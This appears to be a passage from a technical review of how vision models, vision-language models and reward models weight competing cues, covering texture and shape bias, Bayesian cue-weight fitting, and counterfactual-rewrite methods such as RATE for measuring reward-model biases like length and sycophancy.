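No method removes only one cue. Shuffling the squares of an image breaks outlines, mixes objects with their backgrounds and creates false edges where the squares meet. Blurring removes surface detail but also weakens the edges that define shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave traces of the suppressed cue and can introduce artefacts.

Altered pictures may also be unlike anything in a network's training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that when accuracy falls after part of an input is removed, the cause could be the missing information or the unfamiliar input. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes the same problem in methods that replace parts of an input with fixed values, such as an average colour. Retraining the network on altered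 pictures can make them familiar, but it produces a different network from the one under study and, as *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) notes, can require a lot of computation.

When local shape was disrupted, the version of ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% of its accuracy, compared with 28% for the other version. Modern training may have made the network less dependent on local shape, but unfamiliarity with damaged pictures could also explain part of the difference. The altered pictures used in modern training may have made the network better at coping with damage, a possibility Burgert and colleagues mention for pretrained networks in general.

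Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, tried to avoid artificial pictures by studying texture in unaltered photographs. They recorded how a network classified pictures of pure texture, then matched each photograph to the texture that typically produced the most similar output. Accuracy was up to 66% higher on photographs that had the usual texture for their class.

This comparison is partly circular. If a network mistakes a photograph for a honeycomb, its output will resemble its output for honeycomb-like textures, so the method will tend to assign one of those textures whether or not the photograph contains it. People choosing among four textures agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The assigned textures are therefore often visible, but not reliably enough to show that they caused the errors.

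### What survives of the original claim

Wolff and Wolff replicated the original conflict result, obtaining almost the same score for ResNet-50 on the same images. But their other results show that the score depends on the images as well as the network. A white background was enough to reverse the preference for texture, so the claim that CNNs prefer texture in general is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues did not claim that the bias was inherent in CNNs.

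Networks with basic training seem to differ from people, but the difference may not be specific to texture. In the removal test, people answered by choosing names instead of icons and still coped better than the basic ResNet-50 with every kind of damage.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, even though it contains small shapes. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of an object's parts as local shape. A network that recognizes bottles by their necks could therefore count as using texture in the first study and shape in the second. Both studies are consistent with the narrower claim that ordinary CNNs rely heavily on local detail.

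In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks can use the overall arrangement of an image's parts. They generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognizes both. Because the pieces are identical, local detail alone cannot distinguish the two pictures.

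Among 86 networks, scores ranged from close to chance, which is below 2%, to nearly as high as people's. Two networks of similar design, each about 75% accurate on ImageNet, scored 24% and 78%, and the higher-scoring one had learned from pictures paired with text. Training on repainted pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias on conflict images but barely changed this score. Much of the apparent gain in shape bias may therefore have come from weaker use of texture rather than from better recognition of how an object's parts fit together.

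## Can a model's cue weights be fitted as a person's are?

Shape bias measures how often a model follows each cue when cues conflict, but not how strongly each cue influences the answer. Psychologists measure that influence in people by making each cue less reliable in steps and tracking how the judgement shifts. Researchers have now done the same with vision-language models, which take both text and images as input.

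In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Josh Barua, Kyle Mahowald and William Rudman assembled 2,765 questions, each with an image that supports one answer and a short passage that supports another. For example, one question is about the colour of the sky, which is clear and blue in the image but overcast and grey in the passage. A thousand questions are about scanned documents, a thousand are about everyday photographs, and the rest are about real-world scenes such as traffic lights.

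The researchers blurred each image at six levels, from no blur to a radius of 32 pixels. They also replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in each passage with random words, in steps of 20%. Combining every blur level with every replacement level gave 36 versions of each question.

They tested four small open models. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the two candidate answers, as log-odds, instead of counting its answers. The log-odds are positive when the passage's answer is more probable, negative when the image's answer is more probable, and zero when the two are equally probable. They took this measurement with the question alone, with the passage added, with the image added, and with both added.

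### The two-parameter model

The log-odds for the question alone are the model's *prior*, its leaning before it has any evidence. If the prior is −0.5 and adding the passage raises the log-odds to 2, the passage has supplied evidence of 2.5. The evidence from the image works the same way, and is usually negative because the image supports the other answer. By Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale. Barua and colleagues let each piece count for more or less than its full value:

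$$\text{joint log-odds} = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \text{prior}$$

Here $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the text and the image (V is for "vision"), and $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are their weights. A weight of 1 means that a cue moves the answer as much alongside the other cue as it does alone.

Unlike the weights in the experiment on sight and touch, which fell as a cue got noisier, $\beta_V$ stays the same when the image is blurred. The blurred image supplies less evidence, so $e_V$ shrinks towards zero instead.

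The researchers fitted the two weights on the 11 conditions where at most one cue was degraded. They then predicted each model's log-odds on new questions in the 25 conditions where both cues were degraded. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation that each rule explained, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
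| Two fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Follow the more confident cue | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Both weights fixed at 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Two weights and an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Two weights, free prior weight and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

A rule that always follows the more confident cue did much worse, so the models blended the cues. The interaction term, which lets the passage's influence depend on how strongly the image favours an answer, added almost nothing. A random forest, a flexible method that can fit most patterns, improved $R^2$ by at most 0.015 across all 36 conditions, which leaves little room for any other rule based on the same measurements to do better.

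In a harder test, the researchers blacked out random pixels instead of blurring the image, and rewrote the passages to give vaguer support instead of scrambling their words. The old weights predicted the answers about as well as newly fitted weights, with $R^2$ differing by at most 0.021 for every model. The weights therefore seem to describe the model itself and not just its response to blur. But they also vary with the questions. Gemma3 gave text slightly less weight than images on documents but 27% more on real-world scenes.

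### Following the text while weighting the image more

On clean real-world questions, Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the passage's answer, even though it weighted images about 1.5 times as heavily as text. The model's averages show how both can be true.

| | Evidence | Weight | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | +4.77 | 0.48 | +2.27 |
| Image | −1.65 | 0.71 | −1.17 |
| Prior | −0.10 | 1 | −0.10 |
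| **Total** | | | **+1.00** |

Log-odds of 1.00 give the passage's answer a probability of 73%. If the passage had supplied only as much evidence as the image, the log-odds would have been −0.48 and the probability 38%. The model favors the passage's answer because the passage states it outright, whereas the model has to work out the image's answer. Across all models and question sets, the average evidence from clean passages was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the evidence from clean images.

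Earlier researchers described vision-language models as having "blind faith in text". A count of text-following answers can't support that description, because it mixes the strength of the evidence with the weight the model gives it. The distinction also matters for fixing the models, because the image evidence is weak partly because the models read images poorly, and a larger weight on images would not fix that. With a clean image and no passage, they still preferred the wrong candidate on 9% to 31% of questions, depending on the model and the set.

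The fitted weights also have a weakness, which is that they depend on whether the data are averaged first. Most of the weights rose when the researchers fitted them to averages over many questions instead of to single questions. For Qwen2.5-VL on real-world scenes, the ratio of text weight to image weight fell from 1.44 to 1.09, so most of its apparent bias towards text disappeared. Random error in the single-cue measurements may be the cause, just as error in quality ratings distorts a regression on quality and length. Qwen3.5 and GLM gave images more weight than text under both methods.

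Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, had separated the same two influences in a different way. They measured a model's uncertainty about each cue alone by its entropy, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when many answers share it. If $H_T$ and $H_V$ are the entropies for text and image, the relative uncertainty of the text is

$$\frac{2(H_T - H_V)}{H_T + H_V}$$

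With entropies of 0.4 for text and 0.6 for the image, the text's relative uncertainty is −0.4, so the text is the easier cue. In all six models tested, the chance of following the text fell steadily as its relative uncertainty rose. The point where that chance reaches 50% serves as a PSE and measures the model's underlying preference. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL, largely because more of the images were easy for it, but Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger underlying preference for images.

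### Comparing models with the best combination

Barua and colleagues did not treat either answer as correct, so their weights describe a model without showing what the weights should be. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) uses tasks with right answers. In its benchmark, BayesBench, a model estimates where a marker sits on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks are presented as text, an image, or both.

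Ma and colleagues tested nine models and compared each model's error when it had both cues with the error of an optimal weighted average of its single-cue answers. One version of this average uses the formula from the sight-and-touch experiment, with the variance of the model's answers as the noise. That version would treat a model that gave the same wrong answer every time as perfectly reliable. A second version first corrects each cue's answers against the truth, then allows for errors that the two cues share. If the errors have standard deviations $s_T$ and $s_V$ and a covariance of $c$, the best weight on text is

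$$w_T = \frac{s_V^2 - c}{s_T^2 + s_V^2 - 2c}$$

If the errors have standard deviations of 1 for text and 2 for the image and are independent, the optimal weights are 0.8 on the text and 0.2 on the image. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the optimal weights are 1.08 on the text and −0.08 on the image.

GPT-5 Mini combined the cues poorly despite being one of the most accurate models. On the path task, its error from text was about 1% of the error from always guessing the middle of the range, and its error from images was about 20%. If those errors were independent, the optimal weight for the image was only 0.25%, and even a weight of 10% would have more than doubled the error from text alone. Yet the image still affected GPT-5 Mini's answers when it had both cues. Llama-4 Maverick was more accurate than the optimal weighted average, so it must have combined the cues in a way that no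 fixed average can capture. A random forest fit its answers better.

BayesBench also includes a consistency score, which tests whether a model relies more on its expectations when it should. BayesBench treats each estimate as a weighted average of what the model perceives and a typical value it expects. If the marker is at 0.8, the expected value is 0.5 and the weight on expectation is 0.2, the estimate is 0.74. The benchmark then makes five changes that should raise that weight, such as blurring the images or showing the model more of its earlier trials. A model gains a point when the weight rises or stays the same and loses one when it falls. It gets zero if the weight exceeds 0.9, because it is then nearly ignoring what it perceives. Over three tasks, the total can range from −15 to 15.

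GPT-5 Mini's published scores add up to 11.9, the highest total. A model can have the highest consistency score and still combine text and images badly. The score counts the direction of each change but not its size, and the researchers calculated the effects of blur from image-only trials.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, varied the reliability of both cues. They showed six vision-language models a marker on a ruled line and gave its position in a sentence, either exactly or as a range. They combined six levels of blur and noise in the image with six range widths, which made another grid of 36 conditions. When the cues disagreed, they differed by 5% or 10% of the line's length. Xie and Alanwar then regressed the answers on the two positions to get the weight on the image in each condition.

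All six models gave the image more weight in the conditions where an ideal observer would, but they adjusted too little. If the ideal weight rose by 0.4 between conditions, the actual weight rose by about 0.33 in the most responsive model and 0.04 in the least. These results depend on how the ideal observer is assumed to interpret the sentence. "Between 0.4 and 0.6" rules out 0.65, whereas a bell curve centred on 0.5 only makes it less likely. Under the bell-curve reading, two of the models adjusted by almost exactly the ideal amount. Under the strict-range reading, which fits the sentence better, they made 69% and 82% of the ideal adjustment.

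Between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the middle of the stated range. So, as with people, a weight of 0.3 on the image can come from switching between the cues instead of averaging them.

### What counts as noise in a model

The human formula calculates cue weights from the noise that makes a person judge the same bar differently from trial to trial. A language model has no obvious equivalent. Its *temperature* setting controls how randomly it picks each word. At zero it should always pick the most probable word, but in practice its output still varies. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. All 1,000 became identical once the engineers made the arithmetic independent of how the computer grouped requests. This variation doesn't measure how clearly the model perceived its input.

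Researchers have used several substitutes. Ma and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 and used the spread of the answers. Xie and Alanwar set it to zero and used the size of the errors across many images and sentences. Barua and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring evidence directly from probabilities.

Temperature is a poor substitute for sensory noise. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three models answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2 made the answers less accurate (in one model, accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell from 59% to 34%), but the models' probabilities became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Noise in a person's senses would make both worse. Temperature changes which answer the model produces, so it doesn't just make the same evidence harder to read.

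This problem affects the two-parameter model less. When answers are one token long (a word or part of one), changing the temperature divides all four log-odds by the same number, so the fitted weights stay the same. It would still change the spread of sampled answers and any weight calculated from that spread.

An ordinary network can learn to weight cues by their reliability. In *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained simple networks using only error feedback, and the networks came close to the optimum in nine common perception tasks. Whether a large language model does so on a given task has to be measured.

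### Independent cues and large conflicts

The standard human formula also assumes that the cues are independent once the true value is fixed and that they come from a common source (*Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, 2026).

The useless interaction term, which Barua and colleagues treat as support for independence, is weaker support than it seems, because cues with shared errors can also combine by simple addition. Suppose two equally predictive cues have bell-shaped errors with a correlation of 0.6. The ideal observer still adds up the evidence, but gives each piece a weight of $1/(1 + 0.6)$, or 0.625, to avoid counting the shared part twice. Fitted weights below 1 could therefore be the right weights for cues with shared errors, and don't prove that a model underuses its evidence.

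The assumption of a common source is harder to check. *Decoding self-motion*, a review of how the brain combines vision with the sense of balance, warns that weighting cues by reliability is not evidence that an observer infers whether the cues share a source. An observer who always assumed a single source would also weight them by reliability.

None of these experiments shows whether vision-language models detect a large conflict between cues and handle it differently from a small one. "Blue" and "gray" have no measured distance between them that a researcher could widen. BayesBench presented the same quantity in text and image, without a deliberate conflict. Xie and Alanwar used only small disagreements and told the models in the prompts that both sources described the same marker. A proper test would keep both cues equally clear, move them steadily apart, and check whether the weight on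 the weaker cue falls. Engineers can also build this conflict handling into a system. *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization* (2026) adds it as a separate calculation on top of existing audio and vision models, which need no retraining.

### Does reasoning change the weights?

Barua and colleagues measured each model's preference before it wrote any reasoning. To test whether the preference held after reasoning, they offered the two answers as a multiple-choice question and let the model reason before choosing. They swapped the answer labels and discarded the 20% to 25% of cases in which the model's choice changed with the label. In the remaining cases, the choice matched the earlier preference 75% to 82% of the time. For the third of cases with the strongest preferences, it matched 82% to 94% of the time.

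Reasoning usually doesn't change which cue wins, but it can still shift the weights. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) followed 18 models as they reasoned about science and mathematics problems. Most settled on an answer early and then became more confident in it. Models trained to reason corrected more of their first answers. In one family, these corrections helped most when the problem came with full text and least when everything was in the image, which suggests that reasoning can affect text and image cues unequally.

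*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model can reason its way to a confident conclusion from an unclear image, so log-odds measured after reasoning could be extreme even when the evidence was weak. To measure the weights after reasoning, researchers would need to let the model reason in the single-cue measurements too, and estimate its preferences from many repeated answers. Comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning model is not enough. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) found that a reasoning version of Qwen3 did better than the ordinary version in several cases but remained sensitive to accompanying text. The two versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

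### Turning one cue into a proxy

In most of these experiments, the passage and the image are both legitimate evidence, so neither is a proxy. In BayesBench, both describe the quantity the model has to estimate. To study a proxy, researchers must first decide which cue the model is supposed to use. They also need to know how well the proxy predicted the right answer in training, and to vary it while keeping the intended signal the same. Finally, they need a standard for how much weight the proxy deserves.

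Sánchez Villegas and colleagues came closer by adding hints towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's endorsement, to mathematics problems that a model usually solved from the image alone. They measured how much more often the model chose that answer with the hint than without it. Most kinds of hint had an effect, including on models trained to reason. But professors are usually right, so giving their opinion some weight could be sensible, and the experiment doesn't show how much would be too much.

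Familiar associations can also act as proxies. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, and asked models for the object's colour. The colour in the picture was the intended signal, and the word "banana" was a proxy that usually goes with yellow. Asking about the "banana" rather than the "object" made models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the visible colour. In five of the six models, the word's relative influence grew as the researchers faded the colour in the photograph. They could not tell whether this influence was optimal, because their Bayesian prediction was wrong by up to 32 percentage points for objects with no typical colour.

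Their experiments with simulated robots come closest to testing a proxy learned in training. The model OpenVLA-OFT turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one group of training tasks, the same scene could go with any of ten instructions, so the model had to use the instruction. In another, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so the arrangement was a perfect proxy for the instruction. The researchers then gave the robot an instruction for a different task possible in the same scene. It carried out the new instruction 97% of the time in the first group and almost never in the second, where it did the task that usually went with the arrangement.

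A second robot model, $\pi_{0.5}$, also followed 97% of the swapped instructions in the first group. In the second group, it followed the instruction in 28% of trials, did the scene's usual task in 30%, and completed neither in 42%. The proxy's predictive accuracy alone therefore did not determine its weight.

The two groups of tasks differed in other ways, so Xie and Alanwar tried to create a proxy themselves. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on the first group of tasks with a small coloured square in the corner of every picture from the main camera. Each task had its own colour, so the square alone was enough to identify the task. They trained a second copy without squares.

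The model barely used the square. When the square and the instruction named different tasks, it followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the copy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task the square indicated in only 7% to 8% of trials. The researchers attribute this to the model's ability to follow instructions before fine-tuning, which meant that using the square couldn't reduce its errors further. The square also covered less than 2% of the picture, and they tried only one size and one length of training, so a more prominent proxy might have had a different effect.

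The two-parameter model is also difficult to fit to a proxy such as answer length, because length has no single-cue measurement. Barua and colleagues could show a model the passage without the image, or the image without the passage, but nobody can show a reward model the length of an answer without also showing it an answer.

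## What does one surface feature add to a reward model's score?

To find out what length adds to a score, researchers have to change the length of an existing answer and compare the scores of the two versions. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call it the naive method to subtract the average score of the short answers in a dataset from that of the long ones. The result mixes the effect of length with the effects of everything that accompanies it, just as the slope of 1.1 for the two-cue scorer mixed length with quality. Suppose the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones. The naive method will attribute the lower score caused by the typos to negative sentiment, even if the reward model ignores sentiment completely.

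The quantity that researchers want is the *average treatment effect*:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the prompt, and $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are the same response with and without the feature. These two versions form a *counterfactual pair*, meaning they differ in one chosen feature and, as far as possible, in nothing else. A dataset normally contains only one of them. A language model can write the other, but it usually makes changes beyond the one requested. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite responses, and it nearly always corrected typos as well, whatever the instruction.

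### Rewriting an answer twice

RATE removes such side effects by having the language model rewrite each response to change the feature, then rewrite the result to change it back. The researchers compare the scores of the two rewrites, rather than using the original's score, because both rewrites have passed through the same model.

In one test, they measured whether starting with a vowel affects the score a reward model gives a film review, which it presumably does not. They added typos to the reviews that start with a vowel and left the others clean. The table shows the scores for one review.

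| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that starting with a vowel has no effect on the score, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that it lowers the score by two points.

Write $y'$ for the first rewrite of a response and $y''$ for the rewrite of that rewrite. The estimated effect is the score of whichever rewrite has the feature minus the score of the other one. If the original has the feature, so does $y''$, and the effect is

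$$R(x, y'') - R(x, y')$$

If the original lacks the feature, $y'$ has it, and the effect is

$$R(x, y') - R(x, y'')$$

The average over all the responses is the RATE estimate of the treatment effect. Researchers can also average separately over the responses that have the feature and those that lack it, because adding the feature may change the score by a different amount than removing it.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must follow the same distribution whichever way it changes the feature, and the reward must be a sum

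$$R = f(W, Z) + g(\xi)$$

where $W$ is the feature, $Z$ is everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and $\xi$ is everything that it may disturb, such as spelling. Subtracting one rewrite from the other leaves $f(1,Z) - f(0,Z)$, which is the effect of the feature, plus a difference between two values of $g$ that averages to zero.

The first assumption fails if the rewriter adds facts when it lengthens an answer and deletes them when it shortens one. The estimate then includes the effect of those facts on the score. The second fails if length raises the reward model's score more in tidy prose than in messy prose, since both rewrites are tidy. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions only as sufficient conditions, to show that the method can work.

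The formula can also partly cancel bias from the rewriter. Suppose each rewrite adds polish worth 0.1 points. The second rewrite is then more polished than the first, so the estimate is 0.1 points too high for responses that started with the feature and 0.1 points too low for those that started without it. If the two groups are the same size, these errors cancel in the overall average, but they remain in each group's average.

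### How much the correction changes

As the researchers added typos to more of the words in the vowel reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

Their next test used the output of a classifier that judges whether a review is positive as a stand-in for a reward. Length should barely affect this output. The researchers selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment ranged from unrelated to perfectly matched. The naive estimate changed greatly with the selection. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while RATE did not drift. A third test measured how much a reward model values helpfulness. The naive estimate rose as the researchers made helpful answers more complex, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed almost constant. The true effect in that test is unknown, so the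 result shows that these two estimates are stable but not whether they are accurate.

On three real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. One of the models was designed to reduce several biases of another, including length bias, and RATE measured a smaller improvement on length than the naive method did.

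Eight randomly chosen answers in the paper's appendix show where the difference comes from. In comparisons of originals with single rewrites, the longer version scores 0.019 higher on average, but in comparisons of the two rewrites it scores only 0.002 higher. One short answer, about video game controls and written without capital letters, scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and shortening that version again lowered the score only to 0.147, so most of the gain came from tidier writing. Eight answers are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the pattern matches the larger experiment.

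The claim about length bias still needs some caution. RATE treats length as either long or short, so its estimate depends on how much the rewriter lengthens an answer. Naturally long and short answers may differ in length by more than the rewrites do, which would make the naive effect larger than RATE's estimate even without confounding.

Some features are also hard to rewrite. When the researchers had a neutral question about folding clothes rewritten to be positive and then rewritten again to be negative, the result asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". They found no objective measure of a good rewrite and relied on reading samples. However, the method is cheap, and rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

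### Flattery, fluff and fog

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to compare models with people on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). The researchers made 100 counterfactual pairs for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, the prompts were real questions users had asked chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, and for vagueness they used questions about language-processing research.

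Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three language models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

They report two measures. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's:

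$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

Here $\Delta s_i$ is the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version, $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is 1 if most people preferred the version with more of the feature. Neither measure depends on the size of the score difference.

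A model can have the same skew as people and still often disagree with them, because it may choose the flattering version equally often but in different pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models had a slightly lower skew than people but disagreed with the human majority on 41% of the pairs.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs, where random choices would give 50%. Disagreement exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon and was lowest for structure, at about 15%. The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. The judges had a different weakness, choosing the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

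The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs. A model unaffected by length would do so in about half of them, because leftover differences between the versions would tip the score either way. Compared with that baseline, the bias towards length is modest, which fits the small effects in *RATE*. But people preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, so the models' bias is large relative to human preferences.

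The vagueness pairs may not isolate vagueness. GPT-4o was instructed to make an answer vaguer by touching on a wider range of topics, and to make it specific again by going deeper into one. In the paper's example, the vague answer is also a series of labelled points, while the specific one is ordinary prose. The models strongly prefer structured answers, so structure could account for some of the apparent preference for vagueness. RATE can't cancel a side effect that occurs in only one direction of rewriting.

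### How reliable are the human votes?

The comparison with people is limited by their votes, which were often divided. The published agreement rates imply that, among pairs with a clear majority, all three people agreed on 56 of 98 (57%) for vagueness but only 14 of 89 (16%) for length. Three people choosing between two answers by tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time. Participants could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer, but the vote on any single length pair is still weak evidence of what people prefer. Their overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable than the pair-by-pair comparison, so skew is the better measure for length.

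Agreement was highest for vagueness, where the researchers served as the three judges because the questions required expertise. They knew what the study was about, which may have made their votes more uniform.

People can prefer the wrong thing even when they all agree. A reward model that perfectly matched the human votes on sycophancy would choose the more flattering answer about half the time, but developers might reasonably want a model that never chooses it.

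### From training labels to reward scores

For each pair of answers, Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the difference in each feature and correlated it with which answer was chosen. Across the five features, the correlation averaged +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's.

In 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data, the labels favoured the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was structured. When only one contained jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn from these imbalances to reward structure and jargon in themselves.

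That explanation does not account for all five features. For length and vagueness, the correlations in the training labels were about the same as those for people judging the rewritten pairs. If the models had learned only the average preference in their labels, their preferences on both features should have been closer to people's. They may instead have learned to use these features when better evidence of quality was hard to extract, as Hermann and colleagues' networks did with easily available cues.

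To correct the models, the researchers used *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds edited examples to the training data. They selected training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then trained the model to keep preferring the original winner. Each feature needed 500 to 1,000 edited pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

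| Feature | Change in skew (percentage points) | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The average improvement therefore comes almost entirely from vagueness and jargon. The intervals for the other three features include zero, and disagreement on sycophancy and structure may have increased. The training pairs make such an increase likely because the added feature always appears in the losing answer, so the model learns to penalize the feature whether or not it previously rewarded it too much. The model's skew on structure already matched people's, so any penalty moved it away from theirs.

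### Searching for features nobody has listed

Testing a fixed list of biases can only reveal the ones someone thought to include. Fein and colleagues measured five high-quality reward models in 2026 and found the familiar preferences for length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and new biases related to answer order and the styles of particular language models.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates the search for biases. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that seem common in the high-scoring answers. Another model adds each feature to existing answers. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the answers without it. The program keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them and repeats the test.

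The researchers applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. Across 20 topics, the search produced 17 candidate biases, ten of which held up on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by accident, after one sampled answer contained a typo. Typos lowered the reward by 0.40 points and doubled words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces raised it by 0.91. The judge almost never preferred the answers with triple spaces.

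A more worrying result came from questions about events that never happened. Adding plausible false details to the answers raised the reward by 2.52 points, which corresponds to a 93% probability of being preferred under the logistic formula for reward models. However, the judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time.

The effect of a feature also depends on the prompt. Turning an answer into a list changed the reward by only 0.02 points on average across a broad mixture of prompts, but added 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. A single figure for the effect of lists would hide this difference.

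Wang and colleagues usually compared a rewritten answer with the original, so the rewriter's side effects do not cancel as they do in RATE. They tried to limit the problem by checking each bias with rewriters from three companies. This guards against one model's quirks, but not against side effects that all three share, such as tidying up prose.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each explanation in both directions. For example, if the explanation is that the better-scoring answer gives steps in order, adding ordered steps to the other answer should raise its reward, and removing them from the better-scoring one should lower it. Explanations that passed both tests became positive examples for further training. If the rewriter improves every answer it edits, an explanation would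 pass the first test for the wrong reason but fail the second, so using both tests gives some protection against side effects of rewriting. The tests do not measure the size of the feature's effect.

After training, 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both tests, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations. About 25% would pass if the edits moved the reward up or down at random. Passing both tests doesn't prove that an explanation is right. For example, one explanation was that the reward model gave higher scores to answers that asked which kind of wave the user meant. Adding such a question raised the reward by 2.47 points, but the edit also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. Removing a similar request from the other answer lowered the reward by only 0.31 points.

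He and colleagues examined cases where the scores of a reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, conflicted with human judgments, and found six features of answers that the model might be rewarding: padding, formal wording, repeating the user's details, adding related topics, sounding more decisive and giving precise statements of uncertainty. The last could be hard to recognize as a bias, because an answer that gives a confidence range looks more careful even if the range is invented.

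They then retrained the model on losing answers with these habits added, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the six habits accounts for only about 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model write each candidate feature as a short program, such as a check for the word "never". They run the programs on a dataset, keep the features that predict a label, and confirm the association on separate examples. Finally, they edit the feature out of individual texts and see whether a trained model's prediction changes.

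The search selected ten features for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. Neither model relied on a contrast between words such as "always" in one sentence and "never" in the other, even though this contrast multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten. On film reviews, 13 predictive word features had enough examples to test, and BERT's predictions did not measurably depend on any of them individually.

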